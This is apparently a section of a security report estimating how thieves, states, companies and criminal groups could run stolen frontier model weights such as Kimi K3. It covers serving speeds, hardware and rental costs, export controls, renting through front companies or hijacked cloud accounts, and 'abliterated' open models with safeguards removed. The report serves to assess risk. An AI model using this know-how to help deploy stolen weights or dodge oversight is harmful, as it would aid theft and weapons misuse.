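When DeepSeek released its V4 model, SGLang could run it on AMD's MI355X chips the same day, but each user got only one or two tokens per second, much slower than most people read. AMD's engineers then replaced much of the slow code. Shan, Quilici and Chen report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026) that by day 26 the same type of chip produced more than a hundred times as many tokens in total. AMD's own engine, ATOM, could at first serve only one person at a time. But on Nvidia's chips, vLLM and SGLang both ran V4 well from the start.

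A recipient's first port of a stolen model could be as slow as SGLang's first port to AMD's chips. Whether that matters depends on how many tokens the recipient needs and how soon.

### Speed for a single user

Eight chips that each read 8 TB of memory per second could in theory read K3's roughly 100 GB of active weights 640 times per second, generating one token each time. LMSYS's first working version generated 44.3 tokens per second. On chips of that speed, reading the weights would account for less than a tenth of the time per token, and the rest was mostly overhead.

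LMSYS raised the speed to 112.5 tokens per second in fifteen stages, which fall into four groups.

| Type of change | Gain in tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Merging small operations and removing needless copying | 19.9 |
| Faster code from Nvidia for particular steps | 10.3 |
| Faster exchange of results between chips | 27.6 |
| Running independent steps at the same time | 10.4 |

The split is approximate, because LMSYS estimated two of the early speeds and some unrelated improvements arrived during the work.

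Communication between chips brought the largest gain. When several chips share a model, each usually calculates a part of every layer. They must add up their partial results before any can start the next layer. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, timed these exchanges on a cluster of Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for export. Even a tiny exchange took about 33 microseconds, mostly because of the software that starts it. If K3 needed one such exchange for each of its 185 attention and expert layers, the exchanges would take 6.1 milliseconds per token. That alone would limit the model to 164 tokens per second, however fast the chips were.

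A recipient could make many of these improvements, but each one can introduce errors. LMSYS tested its changes on a set of school mathematics problems. Nvidia was less careful with DeepSeek V4. Its TensorRT-LLM engine contained code for a smaller version of the model and stopped with an error on the large one, so Nvidia's engineers removed the check that caused the error. The engine then ran but produced invalid text for more than a week, until Shan and colleagues found the cause.

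### Many users at once

Batching spreads the work of reading the weights over many users. The engine processes the next step of many conversations together, reading each weight only once for all the conversations that need it.

Batching works less well for a mixture of experts because different users' tokens go to different experts, as Mazurek and Schreiber (2025) explain in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*. The first few users in a batch mostly add to the expert weights the machine has to read, and many tokens share the same experts only in large batches. Liu shows that the formula used earlier for the tokens of one conversation also gives the share of experts a batch needs, if the router chooses experts evenly and independently.

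The table applies this to K3's experts, which take up about 1,450 GB, and adds the 72 GB of attention weights, which the machine reads at every step. The table leaves out the KV cache.

| Users in the batch | Experts read | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98 GB | 98 GB |
| 16 | 25% | 434 GB | 27 GB |
| 64 | 68% | 1,060 GB | 17 GB |
| 256 | 99% | 1,500 GB | 6 GB |
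| 1,024 | 100% | 1,520 GB | 1.5 GB |

Serving sixteen users at once reduces the weight data read per token by a factor of 3.6, compared with the factor of 16 it would be in a model without experts. A recipient of stolen weights with a handful of users therefore pays far more per token than a developer with thousands. But the developer's customers wait longer for each token, because each step reads more data. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe this as a tradeoff between speed for each user and total output. On GB300 chips, vLLM has settings for K3 that produce over 2,000 tokens per second per chip in total, and others that produce over 100 tokens per second for each user, but no setting achieves both.

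The KV cache limits how large a batch can be, because every conversation needs its own. Liu calculates the limit as

most users at once = free memory per chip × chips that divide the cache between them ÷ cache per user

The middle term depends on software. It is 1 in the simplest arrangement for models like K3 and DeepSeek's, where every chip holds a full copy of the cache. Liu calculates that sixteen H20s could then serve about 70 users of a DeepSeek model with 8,000-token conversations. The same chips could serve about 644 if each handled the attention for its own users, but the simple arrangement is 2.4 times faster for a single user. Liu has not yet tested these calculations against a running system.

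Umans ran into the same limit with K3. Its first installation had sixteen B200 chips, each with 192 GB of memory, and could safely handle only two agent sessions at a time. With four or eight sessions, the cache filled up and the agents stopped making progress. Each of the two sessions ran at a comfortable 50 to 64 tokens per second, but Umans called this "a lab result, not a product".

Umans then tried SGLang on the same sixteen chips and divided every session's cache among all of them, which made room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. The chips did not get much faster, since their total output levelled off at 400 to 430 tokens per second in a separate test, however Umans divided the model. If 150 agents all wrote at once, each would get about three tokens per second.

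### Reading prompts and writing answers

The engine has the whole prompt at the start, so it can process thousands of tokens together and read each weight once for all of them. The speed of this step is limited by how fast the chips do arithmetic. The engine has to write the answer one token at a time, and its speed then depends mainly on memory. On the two B200 servers, K3 read a prompt of just over a million tokens in 151 seconds, or about 7,000 tokens per second, more than a hundred times as fast as it wrote. A follow-up to the same prompt took two seconds because nearly all of the prompt was still in the cache.

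When one machine both processes prompts and generates answers, a long new prompt can delay other users' answers. In one of Umans' set-ups, users sometimes waited about 22 seconds for the next token. Splitting prompts into small pieces and processing them alongside the answers cut the longest wait to 1.3 seconds. Large services usually put the two jobs on separate machines, and the prompt machine sends its finished cache to the machine that generates the answers.

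The two groups of machines can then divide the model differently. To process prompts, LMSYS gives each of eight chips about twelve of K3's layers and passes pieces of the prompt from chip to chip, as on an assembly line. With enough requests, this method handled up to 1.7 times as many prompt tokens as splitting every layer among the chips. To generate answers, all the chips work on each layer together.

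Umans' production system uses one server with eight B300 chips to process prompts and a second one to generate answers. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, the pair generated 1,163 tokens per second. Umans had the system ready two days after Moonshot published the weights.

Tuning explains at most part of Umans's increase from two users to 64. The test requests had prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000, while the agents on the first installation had far longer histories. The B300 also has 50% more memory than the B200. On the same short requests, the B200 servers generated up to 430 tokens per second, so the new chips and the new arrangement together increased total output slightly less than threefold.

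### Drafting ahead

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, gives a single user the biggest gain in speed. In LMSYS's test, it raised K3's speed from 112.5 to about 423 tokens per second. vLLM's speed rose from 118 to 370 tokens per second on sixteen GB300 chips. Answer quality stays the same because the large model rejects any drafted token that fails its check.

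The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In vLLM's tests, K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step when writing code, but only 2.6 in creative writing. Checking several tokens adds almost no delay for a lone user, since the chips would otherwise be idle much of the time.

On a busy machine, those checks take time away from other users. With eight agents at once, speculative decoding cut Umans' total output from 174 to 127 tokens per second and reduced the amount of conversation that fit in memory to a fifth. SGLang was checking eight positions per step but gaining little more than one token on average. LMSYS has since made SGLang skip drafts that are unlikely to pass. With 256 users, this raised output by 68 percent compared with checking every draft.

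A recipient with few users would therefore benefit most from this technique but would need a suitable draft model. Moonshot released K3 without one, so outside developers had to train their own. Some checkpoints include a substitute for a draft model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 to predict one extra token at each step, and an engine can use that prediction as a draft.

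### How long outsiders took to match DeepSeek

DeepSeek's service shows how much a developer can gain by combining these methods, and how quickly others can catch up. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its technical report describes serving it on H800 chips, with groups of 32 chips processing prompts and groups of 320 generating answers. In the larger groups, each chip holds only one expert per layer, so it has few weights to read, and it receives tokens for that expert from users across the group. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so DeepSeek keeps extra copies of the busiest ones and regularly updates which experts it copies.

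On 1 March 2025, the Chinese-language news site Wenxuecity (2025) reported that DeepSeek had published a fuller description with figures for a single day. The service had read 608 billion tokens, more than half of them from a stored cache, and written 168 billion, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). It used about 227 servers on average, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' repost of the description, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens per second, so the service must have been writing around 90,000 answers at a time. By then DeepSeek had reduced the size of each group of chips that wrote answers to 144, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

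The SGLang developers came close to DeepSeek's efficiency about two months later, on 5 May. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes their test on 96 H100 chips. With 2,000-token prompts, each eight-chip server generated 22,282 tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as with a plain setup on the same machines. In conditions closer to DeepSeek's published test, each server generated 17,373 tokens per second, 6.6 percent fewer than DeepSeek's servers did.

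The comparison somewhat favors SGLang. The second figure simulates speculative decoding and assumes that 70 percent of drafted tokens are accepted. The developers also tested reading and writing separately, as DeepSeek had, so neither job could delay the other. However, DeepSeek's servers averaged only 14,800 tokens per second in real use, according to DeepSeek's *open infra index*.

Two months is also too short an estimate for someone working alone. DeepSeek released the weights and described the basic design in December 2024, more than four months before SGLang matched it. During those months, DeepSeek also published its code for sending tokens between chips, multiplying the experts' weights and balancing the load, and SGLang used all three. Engineers from Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other companies helped SGLang.

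But nobody has to repeat that work for a model of similar design. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how the SGLang developers had applied the method to Kimi K2 on 128 H200 chips by 20 July 2025. In September, LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reported 5,700 output tokens per second for each server of eight H20s, with longer prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), from the same month, reported 13,386 tokens per second for each GB200 chip, 4.8 times the H100 result. vLLM adopted the same techniques and reached 2,200 tokens per second per H200.

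So a recipient of a fairly conventional model could start with free software that wastes little of the hardware. If the stolen model's design did not fit that software, the recipient would have to fall back on the plain arrangement that SGLang improved on fivefold.

### What each speed is enough for

DeepSeek V4 ran at one token per second on AMD's chips on the first day, which amounts to 86,400 tokens in 24 hours. Unsloth gives a speed of 20 tokens per second for compressed versions of K3 on B200 chips, or 1.7 million a day. Umans' 1,163 per second comes to 100 million a day. What a recipient can do with these tokens depends on how long the model reasons and how much its agents write, so the following examples are rough.

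Suppose someone asks the model 100 difficult, expert-level questions, for instance about making a weapon, and it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each. The 20,000 figure is an assumption, but K3 always reasons before it answers, and does so at length, according to vLLM. The table counts one long agent task as 150,000 tokens, the session length Umans used to estimate the capacity of its B200 servers. This overstates how much the model writes, because much of an agent's session consists of files and tool results that it only reads.

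The figure for a thousand agents comes from LMSYS's replay of real coding sessions. Eight GB300 chips ran 48 sessions at a total of 541 tokens per second, or about 11 per agent. At that pace, a thousand agents would generate about 970 million tokens in 24 hours.

| Use | Tokens written | At 1 per second | At 20 per second | At 1,163 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 expert questions | 2 million | 23 days | 28 hours | half an hour |
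| One long agent task | 150,000 | 42 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| A day's work by 1,000 agents | 970 million | 31 years | 18 months | 10 days |

The 1,163 tokens per second are spread over 64 requests, which leaves about 18 for each, so the agent task takes about as long as it would at 20 tokens per second. A system tuned for one user would be much faster. At LMSYS's 423 tokens per second, the task would take six minutes.

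Very poor serving is enough for the expert questions. A person who has planned a crime for months can wait three weeks for the answers, and would get the most important ones on the first day. One token per second is also enough for the long agent task when speed doesn't matter, such as when the agent looks for flaws in a copy of a program, but each failed attempt would take almost two days. An agent that breaks into a live network at that speed would give defenders many more hours to notice it. Twenty tokens per second, which needs no special tuning, removes most of this disadvantage.

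Running a thousand agents requires either efficient serving or a great many chips. At LMSYS's efficiency, they would need 21 groups of eight GB300s, or 168 chips. When LMSYS ran the same sessions with the full cache on every chip, output collapsed at 16 sessions per group, so a thousand agents would need more than 500 chips. Training a smaller model on the stolen model's answers could be similarly demanding. Generating a billion tokens of training text would take ten days on Umans' system and a year and a half at 20 tokens per second.

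The hardware needed to sell access depends on the number of customers. DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens a day in early 2025 are about 1,700 times what Umans' sixteen B300s could write, although K3 is a much larger model and harder to serve. A recipient competing for the general public would need thousands of chips and good software. A criminal group with one well-tuned pair of servers could answer 64 customers at a time. At the rent of $50 an hour per server assumed earlier, a million tokens would cost the group about $24 with the pair fully busy, compared with more than $300 for a single user on LMSYS's first version. The group could not undercut a developer at $24, but it could probably sell to customers whom no developer would serve.

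## Which recipients can get the hardware

Two servers like those Umans uses to run K3, with eight B300 chips each, cost about $149 an hour to rent on demand in November 2026. That is about $75 per server, half again as much as the $50 assumed so far. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median hourly price of $9.32 for one B300 on demand and $5.02 for one reserved in advance. At those prices, a million tokens from a fully busy pair of servers would cost about $36 on demand or $19 with a reservation. Many small businesses could pay that, but a recipient also has to find someone who will sell or rent it the machines, and people who can get the model to run on them.

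### Machines that hold K3 whole

K3's files take up 1,560 GB, less than 2 percent more than the 1,536 GB of memory in a server with eight B200 chips. A B300 has 50 percent more memory than a B200, which is why Umans lists the smallest Nvidia setup for K3 as one B300 server or two B200 servers. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* lists the minimum as eight GB300 chips, or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X chips. AMD (2026) had tested K3 on a single server with eight MI355X chips by the day the weights came out.

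Older chips also work if there are enough of them. The number of chips has to divide the model's dimensions evenly. Hyperstack, a cloud company, explains that 32 is the only number of 80 GB chips that works for K3. Sixteen would have too little memory, and 24 would have enough but doesn't evenly divide 7,168, one of the model's dimensions.

| Chips | Total memory | Rent per hour, November 2026 | Tokens per second for one user |
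|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2,304 GB | $75 | 172 with drafting |
| 8 AMD MI355X | 2,304 GB | – | 118 with drafting |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 3,072 GB | $128 | 80 without drafting |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2,256 GB | $74 | 17 without drafting |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 2,560 GB | $125 | – |

The rents are Sarı's medians multiplied by the number of chips. Umans measured the B200 speed and quotes the B300 and MI355X speeds from another hosting company, Wafer, which used a draft model and shorter prompts. Hyperstack rented out its 32 H100s for $64 an hour on terms that let it take them back at any time.

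The H200 speed comes from a user's report on Moonshot AI's download page. That report is also the best evidence of how much skill the job takes. The user had two servers and the published software. vLLM failed because a fault made it load 130 GB of weights onto each chip instead of 98 GB, which left too little room for the KV cache. SGLang worked after two small repairs, although its developers had not yet tested that set-up. The model was ready 13 minutes after each start, but it ran slowly because the H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit weights directly and has to expand them first. With 54 requests at once, total speed rose to 147 tokens per second. At that speed, the 100 expert questions from the earlier example would take under four hours and cost about $280.

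Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips because, according to Hyperstack, K3 runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) dismisses the recommendation as "a footnote". It is sensible advice for a company with thousands of customers, but treating it as the minimum for running a stolen model of this size would overstate the need eightfold.

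### Smaller machines for compressed versions

The compressed versions of K3 run on machines that fit under a desk, but they are less accurate than the full model. Unsloth says its smallest version needs 610 GB of memory and the one it calls 2-bit needs 880 GB.

One such machine is a workstation with a single GB300 chip and 748 GB of memory, split between the chip and an ordinary processor, so it could hold Unsloth's 711 GB version. Supermicro sells one for $92,887, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100*, and Brecher (2026) reported a similar one from Asus in June, in *Asus launches PC with 748 GB RAM and Nvidia GB300 for $99,999*. ServeTheHome notes that these machines draw at most 1.6 kW, which an ordinary American wall socket can supply, so the owner doesn't need a data centre or special power line. Two of them together would not quite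 hold the full K3.

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, is much cheaper. vcruz305 ran a 330 GB version of K3 on three of them at about 6.5 tokens per second, or 12.5 with drafting on very repetitive text. At the price Nvidia set in February, the three cost $14,100. After loading the weights, they have room for a conversation of only about 8,000 tokens. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before it answers a hard question would run out of space, and so would almost any agent. The same version produced 10.8 tokens per second on eight A100s and 52 on three H200s when writing code with a draft model. The three H200s would rent for about $14 an hour. The speeds are the uploader's own measurements.

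A recipient could also use an ordinary server with a lot of main memory and no AI chips. To produce each token with Unsloth's smallest version, the server would have to read roughly 10 GB of expert weights and 30 GB of everything else, if that version stores the parts at about the precision qtum chose. A server that reads 400 GB per second could then produce at most ten tokens per second.

Somebody with less memory can leave most of the model on disk. Unsloth says this works but is much slower, and doesn't give a speed. A PC with 128 GB of memory could hold everything except the experts and read 10 GB of experts from disk for each token. With a good consumer drive that reads 7 GB per second, each token would take roughly 1.4 seconds, and answering the 100 expert questions would take about a month. It would take longer in practice, because drives are slower when they fetch many scattered pieces.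 Still, someone willing to wait could get answers from a badly compressed K3 on a computer that costs a few thousand dollars.

### The memory shortage

Private buyers had better choices at the start of 2026 than they do now, because the data centres that run AI models have bought so much memory that makers of desktop computers cannot get enough.

Apple's Mac Studio is the clearest example. Unsloth suggests running K3 on a Mac Studio linked to a device with 128 GB, but the pair reaches the necessary 610 GB only if the Mac has 512 GB. MacRumors (2026) reported that Apple sold that much memory as a $4,000 upgrade until March 2026, when it withdrew the option and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000. By May, Apple offered the same model with only 96 GB, according to MacRumors' *Apple Cuts More Mac Studio and Mac Mini RAM Options* (2026). Apple raised its prices worldwide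 on 25 June, and Sound On Sound found that the price of the high-end Mac Studio rose most. A newer model with 256 GB costs $12,299, or $11,219 at the University of Michigan Tech Shop (*Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*). Three of them would hold Unsloth's smallest version of K3, for about $37,000 at full price.

Nvidia gave the same reason in its *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) for raising the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699. Memory for ordinary servers has also become more expensive. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main memory of computers, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4 percent. The average price must therefore have risen to about four and a half times what it was.

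DRAM prices are still rising, though more slowly. The market researcher TrendForce estimates that contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and expects another 20 percent in the fourth, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). Together these increases would triple the price in nine months. Three weeks earlier, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported a TrendForce forecast of only 10 to 15 percent for the fourth quarter. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 percent less DRAM for two to three quarters, so private buyers are unlikely to see relief before the middle of 2027.

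Rents for AI chips have risen as well. Tunguz (2026) reported that the hourly rent for a B200 on one marketplace index rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks of March and April. Sarı's median for November is $7.99, but it covers a different set of providers. For a recipient who needs one server for a few days, the increase adds a few thousand dollars at most. The shortage is a much greater obstacle for a recipient who wants to own the server and keep it at home.

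### Running on Huawei's chips

Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend processors already run open-weight models similar in size to frontier models, so a government cannot rely on controlling American chips to control the use of stolen weights.

vLLM's guide to K3 on Ascend chips describes K3 running on four Atlas 800 A3 servers, which contain 64 processors. vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi K2.6* gives each processor 64 GB, so the four servers have about 4.1 TB, more than twice what K3 needs. Two servers might be enough with little room to spare. The guide covers text, images and drafting, and limits conversations to 133,120 tokens instead of the million that K3 allows. It gives no speed, so the deployment proves that K3 runs on these chips but not how well. The smaller Kimi K2.6 fits on one such server.

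Huawei also runs large models for paying customers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that offers DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen models on a machine with 384 Ascend 910C chips. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* puts the machine's memory at 48 TB, enough for about 30 copies of K3's weights. Software support now arrives quickly too. Chips from Huawei and two other Chinese makers, Cambricon and Hygon, could run DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp the day it was released in September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*. Huawei reportedly claimed same-day support for K3 as well, but that report comes from an anonymous site, 0dev, in *Huawei Announces Day-Zero Ascend Support for Moonshot AI's 2.8T Kimi K3 Model*.

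The Ascend guide uses a version of Moonshot's files that somebody converted to a different 4-bit format, which takes up 1.49 TB. A recipient could also convert weights that a developer had stored for Nvidia, Google or Amazon chips. Such a file may use an unusual number format, split tables into pieces for a particular number of chips, or pad them to a convenient size. An engineer can undo this with arithmetic and some investigation, then store the numbers in whatever format suits the new chips, though rounding them a second time may slightly reduce accuracy.

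Developers have their own reasons to keep weights portable between different kinds of hardware. Anthropic has said that it runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so its engineers must already move the same weights between all three. Google trains its open Gemma models on its own chips, and volunteers run them on laptops, although Google publishes those weights in an ordinary format. Conversion would be harder for a recipient who had never seen a description of the developer's format. But it is a smaller task than working out an unknown architecture, and anyone who can do that can probably convert the weights too.

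### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. These controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek needs thousands of chips because it trains models and serves millions of people.

A recipient needs only eight chips to run one copy of a model, and controls on the chip trade cannot reliably stop shipments that small. In 2025, American prosecutors charged several groups with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. We cannot tell from the cases how many chips got through, but a single smuggled server would have enough chips to run a copy.

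The 2022 and 2023 export controls also mainly restricted chips' computing speed, while running a stolen model requires memory above all. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits, and it has 96 GB of memory, more than the H100's 80 GB. Four servers with eight H20s each would have nearly twice the memory K3's weights need. Chinese companies legally bought large numbers of H20s, and LMSYS has shown that these chips serve DeepSeek's models well.

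Export controls therefore affect how many copies of a stolen model China could run, which is Heim's point, but not whether it could run the model at all.

### Renting under another name

A recipient without its own chips can rent them, though the cloud company might notice. Vast.ai, a marketplace for chips, offers a template for running K3 on suitable machines, which a customer can start "in minutes". Sarı's index covers 75 providers, and renting eight B300s at the median price costs $1,790 a day.

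In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such a check can stop a sanctioned customer who uses his own name, but not a front company with real papers, and the provider still would not know what the customer runs. Since July 2026 providers have also had little reason for suspicion, because many honest customers rent these machines to run K3, and a stolen model of similar size would look the same from outside.

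Criminals can also rent in a real customer's name. The hijacked accounts in the "LLMjacking" cases belonged to companies that had already passed whatever checks their providers made. Thieves charged $100,000 or more in a day to some of these accounts, enough to rent about 55 servers with eight B300s each for that day. A hijacked account might not be able to get that many, because cloud companies limit how many large machines a customer can start without asking. The victims also noticed eventually, so a thief who needed a server for months would keep losing it.

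The chip shortage may do more than identity checks to keep recipients of stolen weights from renting hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". In early November, providers confirmed stock for only 10 percent of B300 offers, 15 percent of B200 offers and 30 percent of H100 offers, though many of the other offers did not state whether chips were in stock. When chips are scarce, providers can choose their customers, and an unknown firm that wants a server immediately may have to wait or pay more. But the shortage hinders honest newcomers just as much, and it will end when supply catches up.

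### States

A state with its own AI industry already has what it needs to run a stolen model. China has companies that design models of this size, engineers who write inference engines for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and machines that can hold dozens of copies. Its main problem would be having to divert chips from its own models. A thousand agents need about 168 GB300s, according to LMSYS's figures, and would probably need more of Huawei's weaker chips. Secrecy would be a lesser problem, because the state could give the weights to one company or laboratory and run the model on machines that no foreign provider can see.

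A smaller state has no such industry, but its intelligence service can afford a server. A state under American sanctions could buy one through a front company or a friendly country, or buy several workstations that sell for under $100,000 each. One server would be enough for weapons research, for studying the software of an enemy's power grid, or for running a few dozen AI agents. Mass surveillance of a large population would take more, so limits on chips would still protect people from that.

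The smaller state's greater difficulty is finding skilled staff. If the stolen model had a published architecture, one or two good engineers could set it up, as the user with the H200s did for K3. For an undocumented design, the state would need specialists in model architecture and in the code that runs on AI chips, and few countries have many of them. It could send the weights to a better-equipped ally and get back a working system, or buy one from a thief who had already got the model running. Either way, it would depend on someone who might keep a copy of the questions it asked the model or sell the same weights to its neighbours.

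### Companies

An established company can afford the hardware. Reserving a server with eight B300s for a year costs about $350,000 at the median price, roughly what an American company pays for one or two senior engineers. Umans, a small company, runs K3 on two such servers.

The law stops most companies from running a rival's stolen model. Doing so is a crime in the countries where most large companies do business, and the developer could find out. An employee may talk, the model may react to a secret passphrase, or its answers may resemble the original's too closely. Many people would also have to know about the theft, because serving customers involves engineers, managers and usually a cloud provider. These risks are much smaller for a company whose own government approves, or for one that uses the model only internally, for example to write code or produce training data for its own models.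 Internal use would also require fewer chips than a public service and reveal much less to outsiders.

### Criminal groups

Renting eight B300s for a month at the on-demand price costs about $54,000. A gang that earns millions from ransomware could easily afford that. If it feared scrutiny from a cloud provider, it could buy a GB300 workstation and run a compressed model in an ordinary flat, and no cloud company would have a record of its use.

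Some of a criminal gang's malware writers could follow published instructions to run a model that free inference engines already support. But a gang usually lacks engineers who can adapt an engine to an unknown architecture, and people with that skill earn high salaries in legal jobs. The gang would therefore probably wait until somebody else had adapted one, or sell the weights to a state.

Known criminal behaviour fits this. In 2023 sellers on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards whose maker reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. GPT-J fits on a gaming graphics card, and K3 is more than 450 times as large. The LLMjacking groups wanted the strongest models and stole access to them rather than running their own. Criminals may be able to host a large model, but they have little reason to try while stolen access is cheap. They would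 have more reason if developers became better at detecting misuse, or if a stolen model could do something that no available service would do.

### Hobbyists and extremist cells

Enthusiasts have run K3 on three small desktop computers, and a few have compressed it themselves on rented servers. They used public files and had help from strangers on the internet. An extremist cell has perhaps a handful of members, probably none of whom can write an inference engine, and it cannot ask strangers for help with a stolen model.

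Such a cell could do almost nothing with a raw checkpoint of an unknown design. But if somebody published a compressed version with a working port, the cell could rent three H200s for half a day and get answers to 100 difficult questions for about $150. This estimate assumes that the stolen model is about as large as K3 and compresses as well. A member who owned a good PC and was willing to wait weeks might not need to rent anything. The answers would be worse than the full model's, but nobody has measured how much worse on the questions such a cell would ask.

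## Whether the delay outlasts the model's value

A recipient who spends three months getting a stolen model to run may find that a free model has become just as good in the meantime. Whether the delay protects anyone depends on two lengths of time, both counted from the theft. The setup time lasts until the recipient gets useful work out of the model, and covers copying the files, writing a port, finding machines and testing. The catch-up time lasts until the recipient could lawfully get an equally capable model. So

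months of advantage = catch-up time − setup time

If the result is zero or less, the recipient would have done as well to wait.

The catch-up time depends on what the recipient wants. Someone with ordinary questions can buy the answers from the developer as soon as the model is on sale, so their catch-up time is zero. A recipient who wants to escape the developer's monitoring and safeguards has to wait for an open-weight model of the same ability, which is a close substitute for stolen weights because its safeguards are easy to remove. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan of the AI security company Mindgard says that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, a copy altered so that it stops refusing requests.

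### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 percent of the time. This test is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required them to have the higher score outright.

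Measured in points, Epoch's average gap was 8, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to another Epoch analysis, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Four months is therefore at the low end of what Epoch's data support. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

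In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag in hacking alone for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

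AISI sums this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. That range understates the lag of V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier itself. AISI's figures show the lag shrinking, but on Epoch's index it has widened slightly from an average of three months in the period up to October 2025.

All these figures describe closed models that open-weight models have already matched. A recipient's catch-up time depends on a closed model that open-weight models haven't matched yet, and matching it may take longer. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, level with GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show when an open-weight model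 will reach 60. AISI is similarly unsure when open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen.

The results for Kimi K3 suggest that the lag also varies a lot between tasks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks itself, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

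K3 is much further behind in hacking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. A stolen model would thus probably keep its lead for less time in programming than in breaking into networks. The lag between Chinese and American models has also varied over time. Since 2023, it has ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7, according to Epoch AI.

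### Equal performance on a home computer

An open-weight model is useless to someone who cannot run it, and K3 needs the same machines as a stolen model of its size. For someone with a gaming PC, the catch-up time therefore lasts until a model small enough to run on it is as good as the stolen one.

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 on LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch's page still gave these figures in October 2026.

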